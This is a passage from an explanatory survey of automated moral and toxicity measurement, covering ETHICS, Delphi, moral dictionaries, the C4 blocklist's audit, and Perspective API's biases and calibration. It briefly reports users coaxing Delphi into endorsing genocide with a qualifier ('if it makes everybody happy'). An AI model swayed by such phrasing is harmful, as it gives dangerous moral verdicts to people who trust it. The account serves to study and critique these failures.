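| ALBERT-xxlarge, trained | 85.1 / 59.0 | 59.9 / 38.2 | 64.1 / 37.2 | 64.1 / 37.8 | 81.9 / 67.4 | 71.0 / 47.9 |

Random guessing scores low on justice and deontology because a model gets credit only if it classifies all four examples in a related group correctly, and the chance of guessing all four yes-or-no answers right is 1 in 16.

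Word averaging came closest to the trained models on the utilitarian part, with 67.9 percent against ALBERT's 81.9, understandably, since pleasant scenarios tend to contain pleasant words. On virtue it was almost exactly at chance, because whether a person is "brave" or "reckless" depends on how the parts of the story relate to each other. On the hard test, it fell below chance on commonsense and utilitarian questions. The filter had removed examples in which the obvious words pointed to the right answer, and in many of the remaining examples those words pointed to the wrong one.

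The trained models also scored much lower on the hard test. RoBERTa's commonsense score dropped from 90.4 to 63.4 percent, which suggests that it too had relied partly on cues in the wording.

Later general-purpose models do well on commonsense questions without such training. But GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, averaged much lower across all categories of JETHICS, the Japanese counterpart of the ETHICS benchmark, which shows that the other categories were still difficult for it.

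Researchers now also use ETHICS to study how models reach their answers. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In each, they located ten attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that affected moral answers. When they removed these heads and tested the models on 400 ETHICS scenarios, the difference between responses to acceptable and unacceptable scenarios shrank by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent when they removed ten heads at random. The same heads mattered about as much for judgments of rudeness, imprudence and ugliness, so they seem to be involved in evaluation generally.

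Liga and colleagues also examined features, patterns of activity that researchers extract from a model and try to interpret. The features that had seemed to detect moral content mostly responded to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt, so using one as a moral detector would be like using a lexicon with one or two entries. The models had more information about moral content than these features captured. When asked which standard a phrase involved, they favored the same one as human annotators for 81 to 92 percent of the prompts.

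### Delphi

The most ambitious attempt to train a model on people's moral judgments was Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They combined 1.7 million examples of these judgments from several existing datasets, including the commonsense part of ETHICS, into the Commonsense Norm Bank and used it to train a language model with 11 billion parameters. Delphi could judge a described act in a short phrase such as "It's wrong", respond to a moral statement with agreement or disagreement, or choose the more acceptable of two acts.

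Human evaluators accepted up to 92.1 percent of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3 percent for GPT-3 when it was given no examples. Delphi could also handle changes of context that no word list can. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save one's child as okay, and killing a bear to please one's child as wrong. The last two phrases differ by one word, and the one rated wrong contains the more positive word, "please."

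When the institute put Delphi on a public website in October 2021, users soon found phrases that led it to give wrong answers. Delphi's output was that genocide is wrong, but when someone asked whether to commit genocide "if it makes everybody happy", its output was that one should. The added condition made the question sound kinder without making the act any better, and it contradicts itself, since "everybody" includes the victims.

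The likely explanation is Delphi's training data. Most of the examples concerned ordinary life, where an act that makes everyone happy is nearly always fine, so giving weight to the phrase "makes everyone happy" would have improved accuracy. Few people would have thought to write an example that paired the phrase with an atrocity. Yudkowsky had raised the same difficulty about smiles. The 92.1 percent was an average over test questions much like the training data, so it gave little indication of how Delphi would perform when users went looking for failures.

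### Whether averaged judgments are ethics

Zeerak Talat and colleagues, in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), argued that better accuracy would not solve the main problem. Delphi's data record what certain people said about certain acts, but its users get answers such as "It's wrong." Moving from people's opinions to a conclusion about what is wrong requires a moral argument, which averaging the opinions doesn't provide. Rzepka and Araki had at least stated their assumption that the majority is usually right, but someone reading a short verdict on a website doesn't see that assumption.

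Talat and colleagues also objected to treating disagreement as noise. Suppose 60 of 100 people accept an act and 40 reject it. A model trained on the majority label learns "acceptable", just as it would if all 100 had agreed, and the 40 people's reasons are lost. The labels came largely from American crowd workers who read a sentence or two and often had to guess at facts that would have changed their answers. A model trained on a fixed set of labels also preserves the attitudes of the time when people assigned them.

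Their last objection concerned responsibility. Unlike a person who gives moral advice, Delphi cannot be asked for reasons, change its mind or take the blame, so the people who build or deploy such a system remain answerable for what it does. Talat and colleagues wanted machine ethics to focus on existing uses of technology, with transparency and clear accountability, rather than on programs that judge any sentence they are given.

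Jiang and colleagues replied that they had meant Delphi to describe people's judgments, not to give advice. They called it a research prototype and added warnings to the website. They also argued that avoiding the subject would not stop machines from making moral choices. A chatbot that answers millions of people already chooses what to encourage or refuse, and it will choose badly if nobody studies how to teach it. In the version of their paper that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, they described Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants and acknowledged its biases and limited cultural awareness.

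That version also draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that people doing ethics could start with the considered judgments of competent people and look for principles that explain them. Jiang and colleagues started with Delphi's crowd judgments and showed how explicit moral rules could correct them. For example, a rule against mass killing could override the influence of cheerful phrases, no matter how many there were.

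The reply answers the charge that Delphi claims moral authority, at least for readers of the paper. It works less well for the website, where a user who asked "Should I?" could be told "You should". The appeal to Rawls is also only partly convincing. Rawls wanted judges who knew the relevant facts, had inquired carefully and had nothing to gain from the answer. A paid worker labeling one-line descriptions may have nothing to gain, but doesn't know the relevant facts and hasn't inquired carefully. Adding rules is more promising, but someone has to choose and defend them, and the crowd data provide no basis for doing so.

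### What dictionaries still do well

Despite these failures, researchers still use moral dictionaries, mainly to compare large bodies of text. One reason is that dictionaries are cheap to run. The GDELT Project's *Extended Moral Foundation Dictionary (eMFD) Added To GCAM!* announced eMFD scores for the project's database of world news, and looking up words in a list of 3,270 adds very little computation per article. But language models have become cheap enough to weaken this argument. At the prices Skórski and Landowska listed for May 2025, sending a million articles of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) would cost about $150 with GPT-4o-mini and $3,000 with Claude Sonnet 4, not counting the instructions or the answers.

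Dictionaries are also easy to inspect. Anyone who checks why the post about the addicted sister scored on authority can quickly find the word "refuses" and delete its entry. Finding the cause of a mistake in Mformer would take a research project. However, researchers can train models to show some of their evidence. Fu and Rizoiu trained CHARM to pick out the words that people had marked as the reason for a label. Its selections overlapped with the human ones by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 without this training.

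A fixed list also gives a text the same score ten years later, whereas companies change and withdraw their models. A list therefore makes it easier to repeat a study or follow a newspaper over decades. But it also keeps its old associations as the language changes, so the eMFD will still link "swamp" with sanctity long after the 2016 election.

Aggregate comparisons can hold despite many individual errors if the errors affect all the texts alike. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) counted MFD words in the explanations that language models gave for their decisions. Since longer explanations contain more moral words, the study repeated the analysis with Mformer, a model that reads whole sentences, and found consistent patterns. The dictionary was good enough in that case, but confirming this required the second model, and Nguyen and colleagues' earlier repetition of the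 Reddit study had disagreed with the dictionary's results.

Translation adds another source of error. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used software to translate the eMFD's word stems into several languages and back into English, and native speakers checked the doubtful translations. These checks can catch wrong translations, but the dictionary's weights still come from Americans reading American news.

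Even an accurate count of moral words may not tell us much about the person who wrote the text. *MFTCXplain* (2025) cites research that compared people's use of MFD words with their answers to a questionnaire about their moral concerns. The two were related for only some foundations, so a person can care about fairness without often using the words on the fairness list.

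## The C4 blocklist: removing web pages by single words

In 2019, engineers at Google filtered the web pages that a language model would learn from, partly with a blocklist of just over 400 words that another company had compiled for a different purpose. No person reviewed the individual decisions, whereas researchers who score texts with a moral dictionary can check a surprising result before they publish it. The filter removed text before pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns by predicting words in an enormous amount of text, so it limited what the model could learn.

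### A list made for search suggestions

That company was Shutterstock, which licenses stock photographs. According to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, Shutterstock used the list to filter its autocomplete suggestions and recommendations. The list covers 28 languages, including Klingon. Staff chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They called the answer subjective and a best guess, since it varies between cultures, and they invited the public to add words.

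The question suits autocomplete, where a mistake does little harm. If the list wrongly includes a word, autocomplete won't suggest it, but users can still type it and search for it. In a pretraining filter, the same mistake removes every page that contains the word.

### How the engineers built C4

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, needed a large amount of English text to train T5, a model that handles tasks such as translation and summarization by turning one text into another. They started with Common Crawl, a public web archive that produces about 20 terabytes of text a month, much of it menus, error messages and gibberish. They took the text from April 2019 and described their filters in this order:

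1. Keep only lines that end in a period, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
2. Discard pages with fewer than five sentences and lines with fewer than three words.
3. Discard any page that contains any word on Shutterstock's list.
4. Discard lines containing the word "Javascript", which are often warnings to turn it on.
5. Discard pages containing "lorem ipsum", a common placeholder text.
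6. Discard pages containing a curly bracket, which usually means computer code.
7. If the same three sentences in a row occur more than once, keep only one copy.
8. Discard pages unless a language detector gives at least a 99 percent probability that they are in English.

They named the result the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. It influenced systems well beyond T5. According to Orr's *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Google used T5 in its image generator Imagen, and C4 made up 12.5 percent of the training text for its language model LaMDA.

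The third filter removes any page that contains a listed word, regardless of what the word means there, who uses it or how often it occurs. It matches only whole words, so "Essex" doesn't trigger it, but it treats a hyphen as a break between words. Since "sex" is on the list, one mention of "same-sex marriage" removes a page.

The rule is also harder on long pages, because it doesn't divide the number of listed words by the length of the text. Suppose that each word on a page has the same small probability p of being on the list, independently of the others. Then

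probability of removing a page of n words = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000, the filter removes about 4 percent of 400-word pages and 63 percent of 10,000-word pages, although the language is equally clean in both. Real words are not independent, but the size of C4 with and without the blocklist fits this pattern. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, give these figures:

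| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filters | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4, with all filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed 30 million pages. These were 7.6 percent of the pages that passed the other filters but held 21 percent of the tokens, because they averaged about 1,400 tokens each and the remaining pages about 430.

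### What was on the removed pages

Google's lawyers did not let the engineers release C4 itself, so the engineers published code that could rebuild it. Dodge and colleagues produced one version with the blocklist and one without it. The blocklist had removed the pages that appeared only in the second version.

They took a random sample of 100,000 of these pages and represented each by its words, giving the most weight to words that were frequent on that page and rare elsewhere. A clustering program then sorted the pages into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31 percent of the pages, were mostly sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Pages about health or babies often have to name parts of the body, which probably explains why the filter removed many of them.

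The other 69 percent were not all harmless, since some groups of pages consisted largely of hate speech. Sorting pages by vocabulary also shows their topics better than their attitudes. If the filter had been meant only to remove sexual pages, its precision would have been roughly 31 percent. But Raffel and colleagues wanted to remove offensive language in general, and Dodge and colleagues doubted that even human annotators would fully agree on which pages were inappropriate. The audit also provides little evidence about recall, because measuring it would require finding the offensive pages that the filter missed.

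The blocklist misses harmful pages that contain none of its words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that tells readers to turn off their antivirus and firewall after downloading cracked software. Following this advice could infect a computer, but the list doesn't flag the sentence because none of its words is obscene. Dodge and colleagues made the same point about insults that depend on innuendo.

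### Pages that mention sexual orientation

Dodge and colleagues also searched for 22 sets of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between mentioning the term and being removed, which amounts to

PMI = log [(share of pages with the term that the list removed) / (share of all pages that the list removed)]

A PMI of 0 means that the blocklist removes pages with the term at the average rate. If the list removes 7.6 percent of all pages and 30.4 percent of those with a given term, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is positive.

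The terms with the highest values were "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual", ahead of the racial and ethnic terms. Since "heterosexual" is among them, part of the reason must be that pages naming any sexual orientation tend to discuss sex or relationships. But the effect is unequal, because a page about a man and a woman getting married rarely describes them as heterosexual, while a page about a gay couple's wedding will probably use one of the other terms.

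When Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed pages for "lesbian" and "gay", they judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these pages discussed dating or same-sex marriage, including debates about marriage legislation. Most of the sampled pages were offensive or sexual, however, and estimates from samples this small could easily be off by ten percentage points.

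The list also removed a larger share of sentences naming Western women (4.2 percent) than of those naming Western men (2.3 percent) when Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied it to single sentences from a 2024 crawl. Their paper, *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared several filters.

The blocklist also affected T5's vocabulary of tokens. Common words usually get a token of their own, but Google's engineers built T5's English vocabulary from C4, where "sex" was missing. T5 therefore splits the word into "s" and "ex". It can still process the word, but the split shows how completely the filter could remove an ordinary word from the model's training text.

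### Removal rates by dialect

In their audit, Dodge and colleagues calculated how many pages in each dialect of English the blocklist had removed. They used a program to estimate each page's dialect because they considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to identify who had written it.

| Dialect assigned to the page | Removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
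| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

On these figures, the blocklist was almost seven times as likely to remove a page in African American English as one in White-aligned English. The strength of this evidence depends on the program. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built it from 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users and described it in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*.

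Blodgett and colleagues used each tweet's location to look up census figures for the neighborhood where it was sent. They averaged the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents over each user's tweets. Assuming that users' language tends to reflect the makeup of their neighborhoods, they then trained a statistical model on how often each word occurs in the language associated with each group. The model estimates how much of a new text comes from each group's language. Dodge and colleagues assigned every page to the category with the highest estimate.

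A neighborhood is only a rough guide to how a person writes, and tweets are more casual than most web pages. The program assigned 97.8 percent of the pages in C4 to White-aligned English. A Black journalist's article in standard English would probably be among them, so the 42 percent removal rate applies to text that resembles a dialect, not to everything Black people write.

The reasoning may also be circular, because the program is another bag-of-words method. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) explain in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* that a tweet can get a high African American score by using many words that are distinctive of that group's tweets. Some of those words may be on the blocklist, which includes a reclaimed slur that many Black speakers use among themselves. A page could then be labeled African American English because of the same word that got it removed. This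 would raise the measured removal rate even if the rest of the page had nothing to do with the dialect.

A later check suggests that this does not explain the whole difference. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports a second set of labels for C4 texts that a classifier of this kind had identified as African American Language. The share that really reflected the dialect was higher among the blocklisted texts than among those that stayed in C4. Suppose the labels were right for half of the removed pages and a quarter of the others (both figures are invented). Then the removal rate for the correctly labeled pages would be

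(0.42 × 0.5) / (0.42 × 0.5 + 0.58 × 0.25) = 0.59

or 59 percent instead of 42. This calculation leaves out pages in the dialect that the program mistook for White-aligned English, and the blocklist may have removed fewer of those. The direction of the difference is fairly reliable, but the exact percentages are not.

C4 contains little text in African American English, mostly for reasons other than the blocklist. Only 0.07 percent of its pages, or about 256,000, were labeled as being in this dialect. If the blocklist removed 42 percent of such pages, there were about 440,000 before it ran, which is still only 0.11 percent of the total.

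### Why the engineers used it

Will Orr interviewed one of C4's creators in July 2022. None of the team's nine engineers was responsible for the quality of the dataset. Google's lawyers would not let them use the company's own copy of the web for a public dataset or publish their own blocklist. The engineers also felt unqualified to define harmful content for everyone else. A ready-made public list solved these problems quickly, and the creator described it to Orr as "the best bad option". The loss of pages about marginalized people was "somewhat expected but not intended".

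Some arguments for the blocklist are good. Checking words against a list takes little computation, even for hundreds of millions of pages, and anyone can read the list and run the code. Researchers can also switch off the filter without changing anything else, so they can compare C4 with and without it and find out exactly which pages are missing, a comparison the audit could not have done without.

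Developers of newer models seldom allow such comparisons. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets, and found that recent ones tend not to disclose their filtering code or its results. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, describes its rules and classifiers for removing harmful or low-quality text only in general terms. A more sophisticated filter may make fewer mistakes, but outsiders can't check that without being able to run it.

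C4 did not fully match its published description. Orr cites a Washington Post investigation that found more than 72,000 uses of "swastika" in the dataset. The word is on the blocklist, so the rule should have removed every page containing it. Outsiders could discover this discrepancy because both the list and the rebuilt dataset were public.

The engineers' wish to keep their own opinions out of the dataset is a weaker defense, because by using Shutterstock's list they adopted its staff's opinions about what to suggest to people searching for pictures. They also decided for themselves that a single word was enough to remove a page. With the same list, they could have removed a page only if it contained several listed words, or if those words made up a minimum share of its text.

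### Word lists in 2025 and 2026

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build datasets from the web, but developers still use them, often with less drastic rules. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, used the German and English versions of Shutterstock's list to filter training text for ELMOD, a small language model designed to run on phones. They ran filters that need little compute early, so that the more demanding steps had less text to process. To avoid losing pages over isolated words, they removed a text only if more than 0.5 percent of its words were on the list.

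A 1,000-word article can therefore contain five listed words and stay in the dataset, whereas C4's rule would remove it for one. But a single listed word is still enough to remove a 150-word post. People are more likely to use slang and dialect in short, informal posts than in long articles, so the new rule may do more to save medical and legal pages than casual speech. Measuring removal rates by dialect again would test this.

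Other projects apply word lists to web addresses instead of pages. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pretraining dataset, uses three lists. The first rejects an address only if a listed word stands alone between hyphens or periods. The second matches a listed word anywhere in the address, even inside another word, so if "sex" were on it, an address containing "essex" would be rejected. The third requires two matches. According to the published figures, the first list removed only 343 pages, or 0.01 percent of the tokens. An address has far fewer words than a page, which leaves fewer chances for a false match, but a harmless-looking address is weak evidence of what is on the page.

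Researchers can also use a list to find text without deleting it. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a search system for the training data of Apertus, a Swiss language model, and uses Shutterstock's words as search terms for potentially harmful content. A person can then read the passages before deciding what to do about them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a topic filter in which a match only sends the page to a classifier.

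*LDNOOBW V2*, an unofficial successor to Shutterstock's list, combines many lists from around the web and has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. Its documentation describes the original as no longer maintained. Its compilers ask native speakers to review the entries, which matters because extra entries can make the verdicts worse, as they did with the Hokkaido emotion dictionary. Under C4's rule, adding words to the list can only remove more pages, and each badly chosen word removes every page that contains it.

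## Perspective API: scoring comments for toxicity

Anyone who writes a blocklist has to decide which words are bad. The alternative is to show people whole comments, ask which are bad, and let a program learn which words and combinations of words predict their answers. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, took this approach with Perspective API, launched in 2017. A website could send Perspective a comment and get back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The service was free and came to cover 18 languages. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

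*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women harassed online in the Gamergate campaign. The staff concluded that abuse makes people give up on discussions, and that human moderators could not keep up with the volume of comments. Jigsaw wanted websites to use the scores to help moderators sort comments, to warn people before they posted, or to let readers hide comments they didn't want to see. It advised against removing comments automatically, because such models always make some mistakes, and against using the scores to judge a person's character.

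### Learning from labeled comments

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". To create training data, Jigsaw paid online workers to rate comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation it came from, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. The workers also answered yes-or-no questions about profanity, threats, insults, sexual content and attacks on identity, and Jigsaw used the answers to build separate scores. One dataset Jigsaw released has about 160,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, about 5,000 workers rated them.

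Early versions of the classifier counted words and ignored their order. Later ones gave each word an embedding and passed the sequence to a neural network, which can learn that a word means something different after "not" or before "you". Training adjusted the network until its scores fitted the labels, so nobody had to assign a value to "idiot". Rieder and Skop describe the result as a statistical "if-then", in which certain words or combinations of words raise the score.

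Jigsaw trained a second group of models on 16 million comments that the New York Times had moderated since 2007. One of these models estimates how likely the newspaper's moderators would be to reject a comment. Rieder and Skop found that other news sites used it too, so they were scoring their own readers' comments by the New York Times's standards.

### "And" in the definition, "or" in the instructions

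Under Jigsaw's public definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and must also be likely to make someone leave a discussion. But the instructions that Rieder and Skop quote told workers to look for a comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that either condition was enough.

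Suppose that 120 of 1,000 comments are rude, 90 are likely to drive someone away, and 60 are both (the figures are invented). Jigsaw's definition of toxicity covers only the 60 that are both, while the instructions cover all 150 that are either (120 + 90 − 60). A classifier that reproduced the workers' labels perfectly would flag all 150, so its precision under Jigsaw's definition would be 40 percent. The other 90 comments would include swearing between friends and polite remarks that somebody found discouraging.

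The second condition also depends on an assumption about how readers behave. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, and research showing that toxic conversations on Twitter attract more replies than others. Toxic comments may still drive some people away, since a quarrel can attract spectators while its targets leave. But the findings show that the effect depends on the reader, and Perspective gives each comment the same score for everyone.

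The labels also depend on the reader. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people and found that, with other factors held constant, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) lists comments on which LGBTQ raters and a control group disagreed, in both directions. Eighty percent of the control group called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, no LGBTQ rater did, and Perspective scored it 0.5. Another commenter hoped that a group of cat owners would die. All the LGBTQ raters and none of the control group called this toxic, and Perspective scored it 0.43. These are extreme cases, but a single combined label would hide the disagreement in each.

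### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw's documentation described the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. The score does not measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognizes could outscore a veiled threat. Researchers have often taken the number literally. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), for example, interprets a score of 0.8 to mean that around 80 percent of users would judge the text toxic.

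However, Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, which few real discussions are. Suppose that 0.7 is a true probability on that dataset, so that seven of every ten comments with that score are toxic and three are harmless. If only 1 percent of the comments on a website are toxic, harmless comments are 99 times as common as toxic ones. For every seven toxic comments that score 0.7, 3 × 99, or 297, harmless comments then get the same score. The share that is toxic is 7/304, or about 2.3 percent.

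In general, if p is the share of all comments that are toxic and s is the score, then

share of comments with score s that are toxic = s × p / [s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p)]

If 8 percent of a site's comments are toxic (p = 0.08), the formula gives a comment that scores 0.7 about a 17 percent chance of being toxic. The formula assumes that toxic comments on the new site get the same range of scores as toxic comments in the balanced data, and that harmless comments get the same range as harmless comments in that data. Real sites differ in both respects, so the only reliable way to find out what a score means on a particular site is to have people label some of its comments.

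In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) compared Perspective's scores with human labels for comments about news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Five workers labeled each of 3,460 comments using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and the majority decided. On all three platforms, fewer than half of the comments scored at 0.5 were toxic, and the scores were too high as probabilities across the whole range. A YouTube comment scored at 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter comment with the same score. After correcting for these problems, Wu and Resnick estimated that 12.9 percent of the YouTube comments, 9.4 percent of the Twitter comments and 7.8 percent of the Reddit comments were toxic. Adding up the raw scores as if they were probabilities gave figures that were far too high.

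The problem matters less for the use that Jigsaw recommended. A moderator who reads the highest-scoring comments first needs only the order to be roughly right, and a change in the base rate doesn't affect the order. But the problem matters a great deal for a program that acts on the score itself. On the site where 1 percent of comments are toxic, a program that removed comments scoring 0.7 would remove about 42 harmless ones for each toxic one.

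### "I am a gay man"

Soon after the launch, users found harmless sentences with high toxicity scores. Jigsaw slides published by Data Council list scores of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" and 0.46 for a plain definition of the word "Muslim". Jigsaw's own researchers gave the best-known example, "I am a gay man", in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). They then looked for the cause of such scores in 127,820 labeled Wikipedia comments.

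They found that "gay" occurred in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 percent of all comments. If 9.6 percent of the training comments were toxic, as in their test set from the same source, then the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

(0.03 × 0.096) / 0.005 = 0.58

or about 58 percent. For "heterosexual", which was slightly rarer in toxic comments than in comments overall, the same calculation gives about 6 percent. A program that knew nothing else about a comment would be right to treat "gay" as a warning sign on this data, and "I am a gay man" offers it little else to go on.

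The main problem was the mix of comments in the training data, rather than the workers' labels. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that Jigsaw had checked the labels for accuracy before the launch. Most of the comments that mentioned certain identities were toxic, because people who attack a group tend to name it, and the data contained too few ordinary conversations in which people mentioned being gay. The C4 blocklist also removed many harmless pages containing the word "gay", but somebody had chosen that list, whereas Perspective's network learned from accurate labels to treat the word much like a blocklist entry.

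Dixon and colleagues tried to repair the model by adding harmless examples. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing the most affected terms, enough to bring the share of toxic examples for each term into line with the rest of the data. They matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. People labeled 1,000 of the article texts and found 99.5 percent harmless. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 random passages. They trained each model ten times to see how much the results varied by chance.

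The test used 77,000 sentences made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". The targeted passages reduced the variation in false-positive rates between terms by 29 percent, while the random ones slightly increased it. On ordinary comments, the repaired model did almost exactly as well as before, with an AUC of 0.959 against 0.960.

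*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) then compared Perspective's first public version with its sixth, which included such a repair. One of its measures is the probability that a harmless sentence with a given identity term scores lower than a toxic sentence without it. Between the two versions, this probability rose from 0.43, which is worse than chance, to 0.91 for "homosexual", and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

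The gains were smaller on real comments. Borkan and colleagues had people label 1.8 million of them for toxicity and 450,000 of those for the identities they mentioned. The new version was better for most groups on comments under 100 characters, where the bias had been worst, but its results changed much less across comments of all lengths. Scoring did not improve for comments about Black and Asian people, because Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups. The repair is therefore limited in the same way as a word list, since someone has to think of each term beforehand. Dixon and colleagues had started from a list of 51.

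They also pointed out that the harm depends on how a website uses the scores. If it deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, people will find it hard to discuss being gay there. But if moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments with the word "gay" will appear sooner than others.

### Dialect and reclaimed words

Dialect is harder to correct for than identity terms, which can be listed, because it affects grammar, spelling and vocabulary all at once. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues studied several widely used collections of tweets that people had labeled for hate speech or offensiveness. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) summarize the results in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, writing that features of African American English were correlated with toxic labels and that models trained on the collections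 reproduced the pattern. The models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect as offensive.

The C4 audit had found a similar disparity, but the program that identified the dialect may have relied on some of the same words as the blocklist. Sap and colleagues' result is less open to that objection because it also held for tweets by people who had identified themselves as African American. When the researchers then told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. So part of the bias came from annotators misjudging unfamiliar speech, and more labels from the same people would not remove it.

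Sap and colleagues' main finding was about datasets and the models built from them, but Hartmann and colleagues conclude from later research that Perspective also flagged African American English too often. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how Perspective's scores could be too high or too low. Perspective gave a higher score to a complaint about violence ending "The police murder us" than to "African-Americans deserve to die respectfully", which calls for violence but is in standard English and contains a polite adverb.

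Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score the tweets of prominent American drag queens. It rated a significant number of the accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers attributed this to "mock impoliteness", in which drag queens trade insults to build solidarity and prepare one another for hostility from outsiders. The insults are rude on the surface, so a classifier trained to detect rudeness is working at least partly as intended when it flags them. But these exchanges can keep people in a conversation, in which case they are not toxic by Jigsaw's two-part definition.

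HateCheck, a set of tests that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, isolates this problem by using the same word in hateful sentences, such as "That's only natural for a queer like you," and harmless ones, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." The researchers tested two commercial services, including Perspective, and two research models. On harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, the four systems were right only about 18 to 40 percent of the time, and the commercial services did worst. Yet all four handled harmless profanity almost perfectly.

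Sabadin and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The training data contained plenty of friendly swearing, from which the models learned that an obscenity can be harmless, but far fewer slurs used with affection. Unlike a word list, such a classifier can learn from context, but only if its training examples show the word in more than one context. Otherwise, it may score a comment based on the word alone.

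Sometimes the context needed to judge a comment is outside it. Sabadin and colleagues imagine the message "don't tell your mum about our chats" sent to a 13-year-old, first by an unknown adult and then by an older sibling planning a surprise present. Perspective would have given both the same score, because it received only the text. Hartmann and colleagues also report that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the published documentation didn't mention. Supplying the conversation would not have been an easy fix, however. Jigsaw lists a study in which adding the previous comment changed some human judgments of toxicity but did not make classifiers more accurate.

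### Other languages and other questions

Perspective did not score its 18 languages consistently. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A website that set its threshold between those scores would flag only the English insult. German had the opposite problem. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found a median score of 0.075 for tweets from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, compared with about 0.023 for tweets from the rest of the European Union. People in those countries might have posted different things, so the researchers also compared German and English summaries of Wikipedia articles. According to Hartmann and colleagues' summary of the finding, German text scored higher than comparable text elsewhere.

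Other failures came from using Perspective to measure something it was not built to measure. In a 2025 study, Gervais and colleagues compared its scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of political incivility. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. A classifier would get that score if, for instance, it found a third of the uncivil tweets and two thirds of the tweets it flagged were civil. Politicians can accuse opponents of treason without using a rude word, so the low score partly reflects the difference between incivility and toxicity. It also means that a study using toxicity scores to measure incivility in such tweets would mostly have measured something else.

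Hate speech is another distinct category, since it targets people for characteristics such as race or religion. Perspective tended to miss hateful comments that depended on background knowledge, and sometimes flagged replies that argued against hatred. It performed very poorly on hate speech in a realistic sample of posts, but Hartmann and colleagues note that it still did better there than the academic models, so a researcher who rejected Perspective had no obviously better tool.

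### Scores that changed without notice

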